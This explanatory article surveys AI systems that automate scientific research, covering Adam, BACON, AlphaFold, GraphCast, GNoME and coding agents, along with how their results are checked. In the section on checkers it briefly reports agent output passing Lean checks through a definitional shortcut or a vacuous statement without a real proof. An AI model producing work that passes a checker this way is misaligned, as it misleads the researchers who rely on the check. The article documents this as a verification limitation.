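# AI systems that automate scientific research: how they work, what they have achieved and how they are overseen

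## What does it mean to automate scientific research?

Automating scientific research means having machines do some or all of the work of picking a question, proposing an answer, testing it and interpreting the result. Laboratories have used robots to move liquids and computers to run statistics for decades. Attempts to automate the reasoning as well go back to the 1960s, but software has carried whole projects from an idea to a written paper only since 2024. Most of that software does research in machine learning, the branch of computer science that produced today's AI systems, and some does research in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology.

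People who forecast the course of AI watch automated research closely because AI itself improves through research. A system that can do research might help to build a better system, which could then do the same. Forecasters call this recursive self-improvement.

### The research loop

Scientists work in a cycle called the research loop. They choose a question, form a hypothesis, test it, interpret the result and choose the next question. A problem in yeast genetics illustrates each stage. Biologists know that yeast makes certain enzymes, which are proteins that speed up chemical reactions, because those reactions take place in its cells. But nobody has found the genes that carry the instructions for making some of these enzymes. In *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery*, Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues (2010) describe how their robot, Adam, looked for the missing genes.

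A program can choose its research question from a list, such as the reactions in a computer model of yeast metabolism whose enzyme has no known gene. Biologists often know the gene for the same enzyme in other species, so the program searches the yeast genome for the sequences that most resemble it. Each match gives a hypothesis that a particular yeast gene makes the enzyme, and there are usually several hypotheses per enzyme.

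To test a guess, Adam grew a strain of yeast that lacked the suspect gene. If the gene makes the enzyme, adding a nutrient connected to the missing reaction should change how that strain grows. But ordinary yeast might also grow better on the nutrient, and the altered strain might grow poorly for unrelated reasons. To isolate the gene's effect, the experiment therefore compared both strains, each with and without the nutrient. Adam could start up to 1,000 experiments a day, and a typical one ran for four days.

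Next, a person or a machine has to read the result. Yeast clouds the liquid as it multiplies, so an optical reader can track its growth. Software smooths the readings into a curve, extracts the growth rate and the delay before growth starts, and tests whether the differences between cultures exceed the noise. The conclusion can still be wrong, because a gene can affect growth by regulating metabolism without coding for the enzyme in question. Adam appears to have made one such mistake because its model of yeast left out that kind of regulation. A confirmed gene goes into the model, and the loop starts again on whatever is still missing.

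Research also involves deciding what order to run experiments in. *A review of active learning approaches to experimental design* describes earlier work on one group of yeast genes, in which Adam chose its experiments to keep down the total cost of finding all the genes.

Other fields divide the research loop differently. For machine learning, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists seven steps, including acquiring datasets and producing a report. All seven can be done on a computer, with no need to wait days for something to grow, which helps to explain why so many automated systems started in that field.

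### Three routes into the loop

AI enters this loop in three ways, all of which use models. A model is a program whose behavior depends on a very large set of numbers. Training sets these numbers by running the model on examples or practice tasks, scoring its outputs, and adjusting the numbers to improve the scores.

A prediction model learns from one field's data to answer one kind of scientific question. The best known is AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's shape. For the yeast problem, a model trained on enzymes with known genes could predict the most likely candidates, replacing the search for similar sequences. The rest of the loop would stay the same. King (2026) argues in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* that prediction alone, however accurate, does not make a system autonomous, because people choose the model's problem, training data and measure of success.

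A coding assistant is a tool built on a language model, which learns from text and code and produces text and code in reply to a request. A biologist could ask it for the script that searches the genome, a layout of the culture plates, and a program that fits the growth curves. The assistant speeds up work at several stages but takes over none of them, because the biologist still decides what to ask for and whether to believe the answer. Jedlička (2026), in *Quo Vadis?*, calls AI assistants of this kind "fundamentally reactive".

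An agent is a language model with access to tools, such as a search engine, a programming environment or a laboratory robot. A program runs the model repeatedly, feeding it the results of its last action, so it can work through a task with many steps. For the yeast problem, an agent might read the literature, write the search script, notice an error in the output, fix it and order the growth tests. A research system is one or more agents that carry out several stages of the loop in a row, without a person doing each one. A laboratory where robots run experiments that an algorithm chooses is usually called a self-driving laboratory.

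Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) sorts AI in science into much the same three groups. It described autonomous systems as being at an early stage in 2025, but progress in 2026 has made that description out of date in at least mathematics. The groups also overlap. Jedlička points out that products sold as assistants, such as ChatGPT Deep Research, already work partly as agents.

Compute is the computing power used to train a model, run it, or carry out experiments on it. It costs money, and *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) reports that agents produce more results when given more of it, even with the same model. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare systems. Benchmark scores go out of date quickly. For instance, CORE-Bench measures whether an agent can reproduce published computational results. In 2024,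 no system scored above 21% on its hardest tasks. According to the same paper, a model from late 2025 reached 78%, and the maintainers declared the benchmark solved.

### From BACON to language models

The earliest programs automated a single stage of the loop using rules that people had written. DENDRAL, which a Stanford team began in the 1960s, inferred the structure of molecules from mass spectra, which an instrument produces by breaking molecules up and weighing the pieces. In the 1970s, AM generated mathematical concepts and conjectures. Sparkes and colleagues note that AM and its successor EURISKO needed more rules to keep making discoveries.

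BACON, which Pat Langley, Herbert Simon and others developed from the late 1970s, searched tables of numbers for laws. Kepler's third law, for example, holds that the cube of a planet's distance from the Sun, divided by the square of its period (the time it takes to complete an orbit), is the same for every planet. An early version of BACON received three imaginary planets with distances (D) of 1, 4 and 9 and periods (P) of 1, 8 and 27. Because distance and period rise together, it calculated their ratio, D/P, which gave 1, 0.5 and 0.33. This ratio falls as distance rises, so BACON multiplied the two to get D²/P, which gave 1, 2 and 3. D²/P rises as D/P falls, so it multiplied those to get D³/P², which is 1 for all three planets. BACON treated a constant quantity like this as a candidate law. *Rediscovering Physics with BACON.3* reports that a later version also recovered the ideal gas law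 using rules of this kind.

In *Models of Scientific Discovery*, Heeffer questions how much of this was discovery by examining what the program was given. BACON's developers wrote that the planetary figures "were contrived to fit Kepler's law exactly". For the law of refraction, which relates the sines of two angles, they told the program to look at the sines. Heeffer also found that Ptolemy's second-century refraction tables, which remained the main authority for many centuries, fit a quadratic formula perfectly, so a program working from that historical data would have found the wrong law. BACON.3 did handle realistic planetary distances by allowing a margin of error, and Heeffer does not dispute that the program could find laws in the data it received. But people had already chosen the question and the variables and, in the early runs, supplied unrealistically clean data.

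From the 1990s, statistical methods that learn from data replaced handwritten rules in much of biology and chemistry. These methods led to AlphaFold 2 in 2021. Meanwhile, a smaller group of researchers connected programs to laboratory instruments. According to King, who led the Adam project, an AI system first directly controlled laboratory equipment in 1990. In the 2000s, Adam automated the full cycle of forming hypotheses, running experiments and interpreting the results in yeast research.

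Language models then widened the range of research tasks that one system could attempt. ChatGPT's release in late 2022 made them available to researchers in every field. In 2024 came the AI Scientist, a system that proposes ideas in machine learning, runs the experiments in code, writes the paper and uses another model to review it. The first version needed a human-written template for each kind of experiment, but the 2025 version did not. By the summer of 2026, Gusev and Bernal Neira were giving groups of ordinary coding agents only a scope, access to papers and tools, and an instruction to make progress and not stop. Within weeks, the agents had produced research notes, paper drafts and formal proofs in five areas of optimization theory and physical science.

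### Who supplies the question, the method and the judgment

The word "autonomous" applies to all of these systems but is not very informative. Adam's builders faced this problem early, when critics suggested that "laboratory assistant" would be a better name than "robot scientist". Sparkes and colleagues conceded that Adam was not an independent worker, but replied that laboratory assistants do not generally form hypotheses or decide which experiments would test them. Both sides had a point, because Adam picked the genes, but people had chosen yeast, built the metabolic model, designed the growth test and assembled the robot.

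*Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) rates systems by who takes the initiative, who executes the work, who judges the outcome and two other criteria. Its scale runs from level 0, where a model only assists, to level 5, open-ended research, which the paper treats as an aspiration. The levels are rough. When a second person independently rated ten of the systems from the papers' abstracts alone, the two raters agreed on the level for only half of them. It is easier to ask what each system contributed to the research and what people contributed.

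| System | Question | Method | Judgment of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| BACON | People, who also chose the variables | Rules that people wrote | The program, by looking for a constant |
| AlphaFold | People | A model trained on data that people selected | People, by comparison with measured structures |
| Coding assistant | The user | The user, with code from the assistant | The user |
| AlphaEvolve (Google, 2025) | A person, who states the problem precisely | The system, which writes and revises candidate programs | A scoring program that a person provides |
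| The AI Scientist (2024) | The system, within a topic and template from a person | The system | Another language model |
| The agents of Gusev and Bernal Neira | The agents, within a scope from a person | The agents | Fresh agents, a proof assistant for some results, and people for the part they have had time to read |

Much of the work in the middle columns has shifted from people to machines. Guo, Di and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous scientific discovery*, expect people to stay central to framing problems and to critical judgment. The evidence on framing is already mixed. Gusev and Bernal Neira spent months building tools to keep themselves closely involved, then found that the agents got further when left to choose their own directions.

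AI systems have taken over less of the judgment in research than the last column might suggest. Of the 24 working systems that Ding and colleagues examined, nine use their results to choose the next step. In seven of the nine, that choice depends on an internal score, a benchmark or an automated reviewer. The developers of an eighth say it has a working loop but do not demonstrate it. Only the ninth, a materials-science system called CAMEO that predates language-model agents, chooses its next step based on measurements of the physical world.

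### Why the checker matters

A result's checker is whatever decides whether the result is right, and checkers vary greatly in quality. Mathematics has the best one. A proof assistant such as Lean takes a proof written as code and tests every step against the rules of logic. The part of Lean that does the testing is deliberately small so that people can inspect it. The checker for the yeast gene is a growth experiment, and the checker for a claim that a research idea is new and worth pursuing is usually a reviewer's opinion.

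Ding and colleagues rank checkers on eight levels, by whether passing the check guarantees that a claim is true and by how hard it is for a false claim to pass. Proof assistants rank highest, followed by tests that a computer can run, then physical experiments and simulators. Human experts rank well below these because a persuasive paper can mislead them, and a language model's opinion of its own work ranks lowest. One project can depend on checkers from several levels. For example, a telescope agent's choice of what to observe is tested physically, but its interpretation of the spectrum may not be.

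A checker that is exact and easy to run helps both in training a model and in using it. During training, the checker scores the model's answers, so the model can attempt a problem thousands of times and learn from each score without a person marking the answers. For this reason, Andrej Karpathy, another AI researcher, regards verifiability as the best guide to which tasks AI will master. When the model is in use, the same checker makes it practical to test a huge number of guesses. AlphaEvolve generates candidate programs, scores them all and builds on the best, so it can make progress even if most of the candidates are bad.

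Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* proposes that how easily AI can be trained on a task depends on five properties: people agree on what a good answer is, checking takes seconds, many answers can be checked at once, the check tracks real quality closely, and it grades answers instead of only passing or failing them. Lean does well on the first four but fails the fifth, because a proof is either valid or not. The yeast test grades its answers and can handle many at once with a robot, but it takes days and the readings are noisy. A new diet is worse on nearly all five. Anyone can propose one in a sentence, but it would take years to find out whether it benefits the general population.

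Wei's evidence is that most benchmarks are easy to check and that AI has solved most of them so far. This supports only half of the law, because few cases show how AI performs without a good checker. Benchmarks that are hard to check rarely become popular, as Wei notes.

In September 2026, about ten thousand agents at OpenAI took 88 hours to prove that the equations of fluid flow can break down under a smooth outside force. Translating the proof into the proof checker Lean and checking it took another 17 hours. Lean establishes that a statement follows from its definitions and assumptions, but someone still has to confirm that the statement means what the mathematicians intended. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a formalization in the theory of gases that Lean accepted although the claim was empty, because one of the classes of objects it referred to contained only the zero function. In another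 project, 34 of 71 Lean tasks passed because of a shortcut in a definition, without a real proof. Comparing a statement with its intended meaning is still far less work than reading the whole proof, because the statement is usually much shorter.

Outside mathematics, checking a discovery often takes longer than making it. Stanford HAI observes that AI can propose drug candidates in bulk, but testing whether they work still takes years of clinical trials. Checking theoretical work that has no formal proof is similarly limited by people's time. Gusev and Bernal Neira have found no major scientific error in the part of their agents' output that they have read, but they estimate that reading the rest would take them months.

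## How does AlphaFold work, and what has it changed?

AlphaFold is a series of models that predict a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. In 2020, AlphaFold 2 came close to the accuracy of laboratory experiments. Two of its creators at Google DeepMind, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. David Baker received the other half for work on the reverse task, designing new proteins on a computer.

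### From a chain to a shape

A protein is a chain of smaller molecules called amino acids, which come in 20 standard kinds. The chain folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein can do. An enzyme, for instance, has a pocket that fits the molecules it acts on. Genes encode the order of the amino acids, so biologists can read this sequence cheaply from DNA.

Finding the shape is much harder. In X-ray crystallography, the most common method, researchers grow a crystal of the protein, fire X-rays at it and reconstruct the shape from the pattern of scattered rays. *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) estimates that a single structure takes months to years of work and costs $100,000 or more. Since the 1970s, laboratories have published structures for about 130,000 different proteins, less than 0.1% of the proteins with known sequences.

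Predicting a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence alone is known as the protein folding problem. Testing every possible shape would take too long. By one classic estimate, a small protein of 100 amino acids has about 10⁴⁷ possible shapes. Testing 10¹³ of them per second would take 10³⁴ seconds, far longer than the age of the universe, which is about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds. Simulating the forces between the atoms avoids this search, but the simulations require too much computation and are too inaccurate for most proteins.

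### How AlphaFold 2 predicts a structure

AlphaFold 2 gets much of its evidence from evolution. It first searches databases for related sequences, mostly from other species, and lines them up in a table called a multiple sequence alignment. Each row is one version of the protein, and each column is one position in the chain.

The alignment contains clues about which positions touch. Suppose position 12 has a positive charge, position 57 has a negative one, and the attraction between them helps hold the protein together. A mutation that makes position 12 negative would push the two apart and might ruin the protein. If position 57 then becomes positive, the attraction returns. Organisms with both changes do better than organisms with only one, so the two positions tend to change together across the alignment. Positions that mutate together are therefore likely to be close in space, even if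 they are far apart along the chain.

These clues can be misleading, because if A touches B and B touches C, then A and C may also change together without touching. The network has to find one shape that accounts for all the evidence.

Most of that work happens in a part of the network called the Evoformer, which Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) describe in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*. It works on two tables. One is the alignment, and the other has a cell for every pair of amino acids in the protein, with information about their positions relative to each other. For a protein of 300 amino acids, the pair table has 300 × 300, or 90,000, cells. Columns that change together in the alignment alter the matching cell in the pair table, and the pair table affects which positions the network compares in the alignment. This exchange happens in each of 48 successive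 blocks.

The pair table also has to describe a shape that can exist. Chemists measure distances this small in ångströms (Å), and a carbon atom is about 1.4 Å wide. If amino acid A is 5 Å from B, and B is 5 Å from C, then A and C cannot be more than 10 Å apart. The Evoformer therefore updates its pairs in triangles. To revise the cell for A and C, it combines the cells for A–B and B–C, for every possible B. This doesn't guarantee that the table follows the rule exactly, but it makes contradictions easier to find and remove.

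Next, the structure module turns the tables into coordinates. It treats each amino acid as a separate rigid piece and starts with all the pieces at the same point, facing the same way. It then shifts and rotates them in several rounds, guided by the pair table. The chain can break during this process, which lets the module fix one region without moving everything attached to it. Small additional networks set the angles of the side chains, the groups of atoms that stick out from the protein's backbone.

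The whole network then runs again with its own output as an extra input, a step the developers call recycling. Some proteins hardly need it. In the developers' examples, a bacterial transport protein reached the right shape early, while a protein from the Covid-19 virus changed shape several times and settled only near the end. After the last pass, ordinary physics software removes impossible bond lengths and clashes between atoms, but this doesn't make the structure more accurate by the usual measures.

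DeepMind trained the network on the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of measured structures. It then used a trained network to predict structures for about 350,000 other sequences, kept the most confident predictions, and trained a new network on a mixture of measured and predicted structures. DeepMind also hid random entries in the alignments and made the network fill them in, so the network could learn from sequences as well as structures.

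AlphaFold 2 also estimates its own accuracy. It gives each amino acid a score from 0 to 100, called pLDDT, which predicts how well its distances to nearby amino acids would match an experiment. Jumper and colleagues checked the score on 10,795 protein chains that were newer than the training data. Chains with an average score of 90 had a measured accuracy of about 89 on average. Individual chains varied around that average, and the correlation between predicted and measured accuracy was 0.76.

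Biologists usually read the score in bands, which *Seasonal effects decouple SARS-CoV-2 haplotypes worldwide* sets out for its models of viral proteins. A score above 90 means very high confidence, 70 to 90 usually means a well-predicted backbone, and below 50 means very low confidence. A low score can mean that the model failed or that the region has no fixed shape. The same paper treats scores below 60 as a fairly strong sign of such a disordered region.

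### The blind test

The evidence for AlphaFold's accuracy comes mainly from CASP, a contest that computational biologists have held every two years since 1994. The organizers collect protein structures that laboratories have worked out but not yet released. Competitors receive only the sequences and predict the structures, so nobody can train a model on the answers.

The main score is the global distance test, or GDT. Assessors lay the predicted structure over the measured one and find the percentage of amino acids within 1, 2, 4 and 8 Å of their measured positions. The score is the average of the four percentages. If they were 60%, 80%, 95% and 100%, the score would be (60 + 80 + 95 + 100) / 4, or about 84. Hill and Stein note that assessors had long treated a score of 90 as equal to experimental accuracy.

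In 2016, the best teams still scored only about 40 on the hardest proteins, which resemble no known structure. The first AlphaFold scored a median of 58.9 on them in 2018, compared with 52.5 for the next team. According to *Before and after AlphaFold2*, it used a neural network to predict the distances between amino acids, then a separate procedure to find a shape that fit them. AlphaFold 2 replaced both steps with a single network that computes the coordinates from the alignment. In 2020 it scored a median of 87 on the hardest proteins and 92.4 overall. Its median backbone error was 0.96 Å, compared with 2.8 Å for the next best method.

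About a third of AlphaFold 2's predictions still scored below 90, and CASP tests fewer than 100 proteins. But the result held up on 3,144 newly published chains without a close match in the training data, where Jumper and colleagues found a median error of 1.46 Å. The CASP organizers also approached four laboratories that had failed to solve particular structures, including one that a group had worked on for ten years. AlphaFold 2's models were good enough to solve all four structures from the existing experimental data.

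### AlphaFold 3 and its successors

Many proteins work while attached to other molecules, such as another protein, a stretch of DNA or a drug. AlphaFold 2 was built for single protein chains, and a 2021 extension handled groups of proteins. AlphaFold 3, from May 2024, also handles DNA, RNA, ions and many small molecules.

AlphaFold 3 uses a diffusion model to place individual atoms, because the rigid pieces that suit amino acids do not suit every molecule. In training, the developers add random noise to the atoms' known positions, and the model learns to remove it. To make a prediction, the model starts from a random cloud of atoms and removes noise step by step until a structure is left. The Pairformer, a simpler network that replaces the Evoformer, guides this process. DeepMind reported that AlphaFold 3 predicted proteins' interactions with other molecules at least 50% more accurately than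 existing methods.

However, accuracy falls sharply when a protein and a small molecule differ from the examples in the training data, and drug developers often care most about new combinations. When researchers changed the chemistry of binding pockets so that a molecule should no longer fit, the predictions barely changed. Both results suggest that the model has partly memorized where molecules usually sit and has learned less about why they bind there.

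DeepMind first offered AlphaFold 3 only through a website for noncommercial research, and later released the code with a similar restriction. Other groups built versions that anyone can use, including OpenFold-3, the Boltz models and ByteDance's Protenix. Boltz-2, from 2025, also estimates how strongly a small molecule binds, which can't be read directly from a predicted shape. Isomorphic Labs, the drug company that DeepMind launched to build on AlphaFold, keeps its newest models private.

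### How biologists use the predictions

In July 2021, DeepMind and the European Molecular Biology Laboratory released an online database of 365,000 protein structures predicted by AlphaFold. A year later it held more than 200 million, covering nearly every protein in the main catalogs. Google DeepMind reports more than 2 million users in over 190 countries.

A typical use of AlphaFold is to narrow down what to test. Hill and Stein give an example from the biochemist Andrea Pauli's group, which had found a protein called Bouncer on zebrafish eggs. The group knew that fertilization depended on Bouncer, but not how it recognized sperm. AlphaFold's predictions pointed to Tmem81, a protein with no known role in reproduction. The group hypothesized that Tmem81 joins two other sperm proteins to form a complex that binds Bouncer. It then tested this hypothesis with experiments, as it would have without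 AlphaFold, and confirmed it.

Hill and Stein found that laboratories kept measuring protein structures even after they could download predicted ones. The number of new experimental structures stayed about the same after July 2021, as did the number that appeared in leading journals. One possible reason is that structural biologists prefer to keep doing the work they trained for. Another is that experiments show details that predictions miss.

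AlphaFold's predictions have made some of those experiments easier. X-ray data do not contain everything needed to reconstruct a protein's shape, so researchers usually start from a similar structure and adjust it to fit. AlphaFold can now provide a starting structure for proteins unlike any already solved, which previously had none. By early 2024, its predictions were the starting point for more than half of the crystal structures solved this way that had no close relative in the archive, and for about 10% of those that had one.

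To measure AlphaFold's effect on the rest of biology, Hill and Stein compared proteins that already had an experimental structure in 2021 with proteins that did not. The first group made up about 8% of the 570,000 proteins in a curated database, so AlphaFold's predictions gave biologists new information mainly about the other 92%. Hill and Stein counted papers on each group from 2017 to 2024, excluding papers that reported structures. After AlphaFold's release, research on the previously unsolved proteins rose by 16–25% relative to the solved ones, and by 35–40% in 2024 alone.

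Biologists had already written many times more about the solved proteins than about the unsolved ones, so the comparison relies on growth rates, which had been similar in both groups before 2021. Papers about previously unsolved proteins were also about 50% more likely to cite AlphaFold, which makes an unrelated cause less likely.

Economists disagree about whether AlphaFold has also drawn experimenters toward unfamiliar proteins. Mohnen and Gans (2026), in *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*, compared proteins that AlphaFold predicts well with proteins that it predicts badly. Where the whole protein had a usable prediction, new experimental structures rose by 41%, but all of the growth came from further work on proteins that someone had already solved, and structures with entirely new folds became less common. They argue that a good prediction reduces the value of measuring a protein's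 basic shape, while making it easier to study how the protein moves or what it binds to.

These results can be consistent with Hill and Stein's. The 41% is relative to poorly predicted proteins, so the total can stay flat while effort shifts between proteins. Biologists can also write more papers about a protein's function without anyone measuring its structure. *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers* (Sun, Choi and Yin, 2026) is harder to reconcile with these findings. It tracked 245,396 experimental structures and found that a long decline in the study of novel proteins stopped after AlphaFold 2. A change in the overall trend could have other causes, such as better microscopes. But Mohnen and Gans's method would miss any effect that AlphaFold had on all proteins equally, so neither study is conclusive.

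In a study that Google DeepMind funded, Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025), in *AI in Science*, compared researchers whose work builds on AlphaFold 2 with other structural biologists who had similar earlier careers. The AlphaFold group submitted experimental structures at a 45–49% higher rate but published only 2.5% more papers. For whole laboratories, the difference in papers was 5.1%. Researchers who built on other leading methods showed similar gains in papers.

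Ampudia Vicente and Richardson say they cannot establish cause and effect, because ambitious or well-funded researchers may adopt new tools sooner. They also infer AlphaFold use from citations, which probably exaggerates it. Google DeepMind (2025) describes the finding as an increase of over 40% in "novel" structures, but the figure covers all experimental structures. The study measured novelty separately and found a positive link with that too.

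Researchers may not have benefited equally from AlphaFold. *AI-qualizing Science* (Divakaruni, Bares and Phalippou, 2025) finds that it helped researchers at lower-ranked universities publish in top journals. Hill and Stein cite another study in which highly productive structural biologists adopted AlphaFold more often, widening the citation gap between them and their colleagues.

### From a structure to a drug

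A prediction usually shows one shape, but many proteins change shape as they work. A transport protein, for example, may open on one side of a cell membrane and then on the other. Experimenters can catch a protein in a particular state by adding a drug or a partner protein, or by changing the acidity. AlphaFold 2 tends to predict a default state, and predicting the others remains difficult. Randolph, in *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team*, quotes John Moult, a founder of CASP, as saying that a "whole string of these problems" is not fully solved.

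Mutations are another weak point. Changing one amino acid can destroy a protein but barely alters the alignment that AlphaFold 2 relies on, so the predicted shape may hardly change. Tests of the model's predictions of the effects of single mutations have had mixed results. Proteins with few known relatives are also difficult because their alignments contain little evidence.

Even confident predictions need checking. Hill and Stein cite a comparison of about 100 predicted structures with experiments, in which an estimated 10% of the amino acids in the highest confidence band were meaningfully out of place. Such errors can matter a great deal to a chemist fitting a drug into a protein's pocket, though they may not matter to a biologist identifying the protein's family.

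Drug development also involves much more than knowing a protein's shape. Most drugs are small molecules that bind to a protein and change what it does. Researchers first have to show that the protein matters in a disease. Then they look for molecules that bind to it, improve the best ones, test them for toxicity in animals and run clinical trials. Knowing the structure can help chemists design the molecules, as it did with saquinavir, the first drug of its kind against HIV. Biologists already knew that the virus needed a certain enzyme to reproduce. Other researchers solved the enzyme's structure in 1989, and chemists designed molecules to block its pocket. US regulators approved saquinavir in 1995, which was unusually fast, as drug development normally takes 10 to 15 years.

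AlphaFold has helped researchers search for drug molecules in individual cases. In 2023 a team led by the company Insilico Medicine used a structure predicted by AlphaFold to find a molecule that binds to CDK20, a protein linked to liver cancer, after making only seven compounds. This is an early laboratory result, and the molecule is still far from being a medicine.

Hill and Stein looked for a broader effect in a public database of experiments that test whether molecules bind to proteins. Through 2024, they found no increase in experiments on previously unsolved proteins, though they may have missed some growth because the estimate is imprecise and drug companies keep many of their experiments private. They think the lack of an increase is more likely due to how little is known about what the newly predicted proteins do than to a lack of unsolved proteins worth targeting. A US government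 program estimates that up to 4,500 human proteins could be drug targets and that approved drugs act on only about 15% of them. If Hill and Stein are right, the recent growth in basic research on the newly predicted proteins could lead to more drug candidates later.

### Why it worked

AlphaFold 2 had an unusually good supply of data. Crystallographers founded the Protein Data Bank in the early 1970s, and since the 1990s researchers have had to deposit their structures there to publish. By 2020 it held about 170,000 structures. Replacing them at $100,000 each would cost about $17 billion. Cheap DNA sequencing added hundreds of millions of sequences, which contain the evolutionary clues described above.

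The problem also had a clear score that competitors could not easily game. Moult told Randolph that DeepMind chose protein structure because it could show "in a clean way" whether it had succeeded. And old measurements remain useful for training, because a protein that folded one way in 1975 still folds that way.

Every team at CASP had the same archive and the same score, yet the next best method in 2020 had almost three times AlphaFold 2's error. Good conditions were therefore not enough, and the design of the network mattered a great deal. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson list similar conditions under which prediction models help, namely a defined objective, a vast number of possible answers, and plenty of data or a good simulation. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, likewise contrast biology, which is rich in data, with areas of physics where researchers have few anomalies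 to learn from.

AlphaFold's successors will learn from the experiments that scientists choose to do now. Mohnen and Gans warn that if predictions discourage scientists from making the first measurements of unusual proteins, the archive will keep growing but the new data will become less varied.

### Weather, genomes and materials

Weather forecasting meets the same conditions about as well as protein structure prediction does. Meteorologists have reconstructed many decades of the atmosphere's hourly state. They can check each forecast against the actual weather within days. The laws of physics stay the same even as the climate changes.

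GraphCast, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, learned from 39 years of these records. It uses the current state of the atmosphere and the state six hours earlier to predict the next six hours, then repeats the step to look further ahead. It produced a ten-day forecast in under a minute and beat the leading conventional system, which solves physical equations on a supercomputer, on about 90% of the quantities tested. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which runs that conventional system, has since put AI models into daily operation. Stanford HAI reports that a newer model, FourCastNet 3, produces a 60-day global forecast in under four minutes.

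Most of these models still depend on conventional systems to turn observations into a starting picture of the atmosphere. Aardvark Weather, from 2025, goes directly from observations to a forecast. Rare events are a more lasting problem. In 2025 Pedram Hassanzadeh's group at the University of Chicago removed the strongest tropical cyclones from a model's training data, and the model then underestimated storms of that strength. A warming climate will produce more weather with no close match in the records.

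Only about 2% of human DNA codes for proteins, and much of the rest helps control when and where genes are active. AlphaGenome, which Google DeepMind released in 2025, takes up to a million letters of DNA as input and predicts thousands of laboratory measurements, such as how active a gene is in a certain tissue. To estimate what a mutation does, a researcher runs the model on the original and altered sequences and compares the results. AlphaGenome matched or beat earlier models on most of the standard tests.

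The same stretch of DNA can behave differently in a liver cell and a brain cell, or in the same cell at different times, and training data exist only for the cells and conditions that laboratories have measured. Even a correct prediction about gene activity may not reveal whether a mutation causes disease. Stanford HAI groups AlphaGenome with new models designed to predict how cells respond to changes, and notes that their predictions still need laboratory tests.

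More computing power is not always the best way to improve such models. Stanford HAI also reports that GPN-Star, a genome model with 200 million adjustable numbers, outperformed one with 40 billion. GPN-Star compares the genomes of related species, so it uses the same kind of evolutionary evidence as AlphaFold 2.

Materials science had plenty of data, but the score used to judge predictions measured only part of what chemists want. In November 2023, Google DeepMind announced that its model GNoME had found 2.2 million new crystal structures, and that about 380,000 of them were the most stable. The system made candidates by changing known crystals, such as by swapping one element for another. A neural network then estimated each candidate's energy, because a crystal is stable if its atoms could not lower their energy by rearranging into other compounds. A slower calculation based on quantum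 mechanics checked the promising candidates, and the results were added to the network's training data.

That calculation assumes a perfectly ordered crystal at absolute zero. It does not establish whether the compound could be made or would be useful. The chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined a sample of GNoME's results in 2024 and found little evidence of compounds that were at once new, credible and useful. Many were small variations on known compounds. Others contained scarce radioactive elements, which rules out most practical uses. Some appeared new only because the model had put the atoms in a strict order, whereas in the real compound two elements share the same positions at random.

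DeepMind stood by the paper's claims and said other scientists had independently made hundreds of the predicted materials (the paper counted 736). Those matches are good evidence that the model can recognize stable crystals, but weaker evidence that the rest of the list is new to chemistry in any interesting sense, which was the critics' main point. A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in California that tries to make predicted compounds, faced a similar dispute over novelty. GNoME succeeded at finding crystals with low calculated energy, but that score is a much poorer guide to a useful material than GDT is to a correct protein structure.

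In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had dissolved the AlphaFold team. Jumper had already announced a move to Anthropic. The public AlphaFold database remains online. Pushmeet Kohli, who leads DeepMind's science research, told the newspaper that the company had changed its strategy of giving each project one well-defined goal. According to 凤凰网科技's *专注Gemini 谷歌解散AI系统AlphaFold团队* (2026), a Chinese summary of the story, DeepMind now concentrates on systems built on its language model Gemini, which are meant to assist scientists and eventually automate parts of their research.

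## Do coding assistants make researchers faster?

Researchers in most fields write code to clean data, run simulations or control instruments, so a tool that speeds up programming could speed up their research. Current coding assistants probably save programmers time, though less than programmers tend to believe, and the effect on finished work is even smaller. Most of the careful measurements are of software developers, whose output is easier to count than a scientist's.

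### From autocomplete to agents

GitHub, a website where developers store and share code, released its assistant Copilot to the public in June 2022. Copilot worked much like a phone's autocomplete, using a language model to predict the next lines from the text already in a file. A biologist who typed the comment "fit a growth curve to each culture" would see a block of suggested code and could accept it or keep typing. Users accepted about 30% of suggestions, according to *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026). This version of Copilot did not run the code, so users had to find any mistakes themselves.

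In 2023 Copilot and a rival product, Cursor, added a chat window to the programmer's editor. A bigger change came in early 2025, when assistants became agents. The user describes a task in writing, and the agent finds the relevant files in the project, edits them, runs the code and uses any error messages to correct its work (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, 2026).

Suppose the biologist asks an agent to leave out cultures that never grew. It finds the function that calculates growth rates, adds a filter and runs the project's tests. A plotting script now fails because it was written for 96 cultures and gets 91. The model receives the error message and changes the plotting script, and the tests pass. But the agent had to choose how little growth counts as none. If no test covers that choice, a bad cutoff will stay in the code unless the biologist notices it.

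The first of these agents worked while the developer watched. In May 2025 GitHub introduced one that works alone on a remote computer and returns a pull request, a set of proposed changes for someone to review and accept. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex can work either way, and some developers run several agents at once.

### What the trials found

In 2023 Peng and colleagues published a randomized trial in which freelance developers wrote a web server in JavaScript. Those with Copilot finished 56% faster. The estimate was imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 21% to 89%, as *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) notes. The task also suited the tool because it was small, the code didn't have to fit into an existing project, and programmers have written many web servers for a model to learn from.

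Cui and colleagues then tested Copilot on everyday work, in field experiments with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a Fortune 100 company. Developers with access to Copilot completed 26% more tasks. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) points out that junior developers accounted for most of the gain, while senior developers who knew their code well showed little or none.

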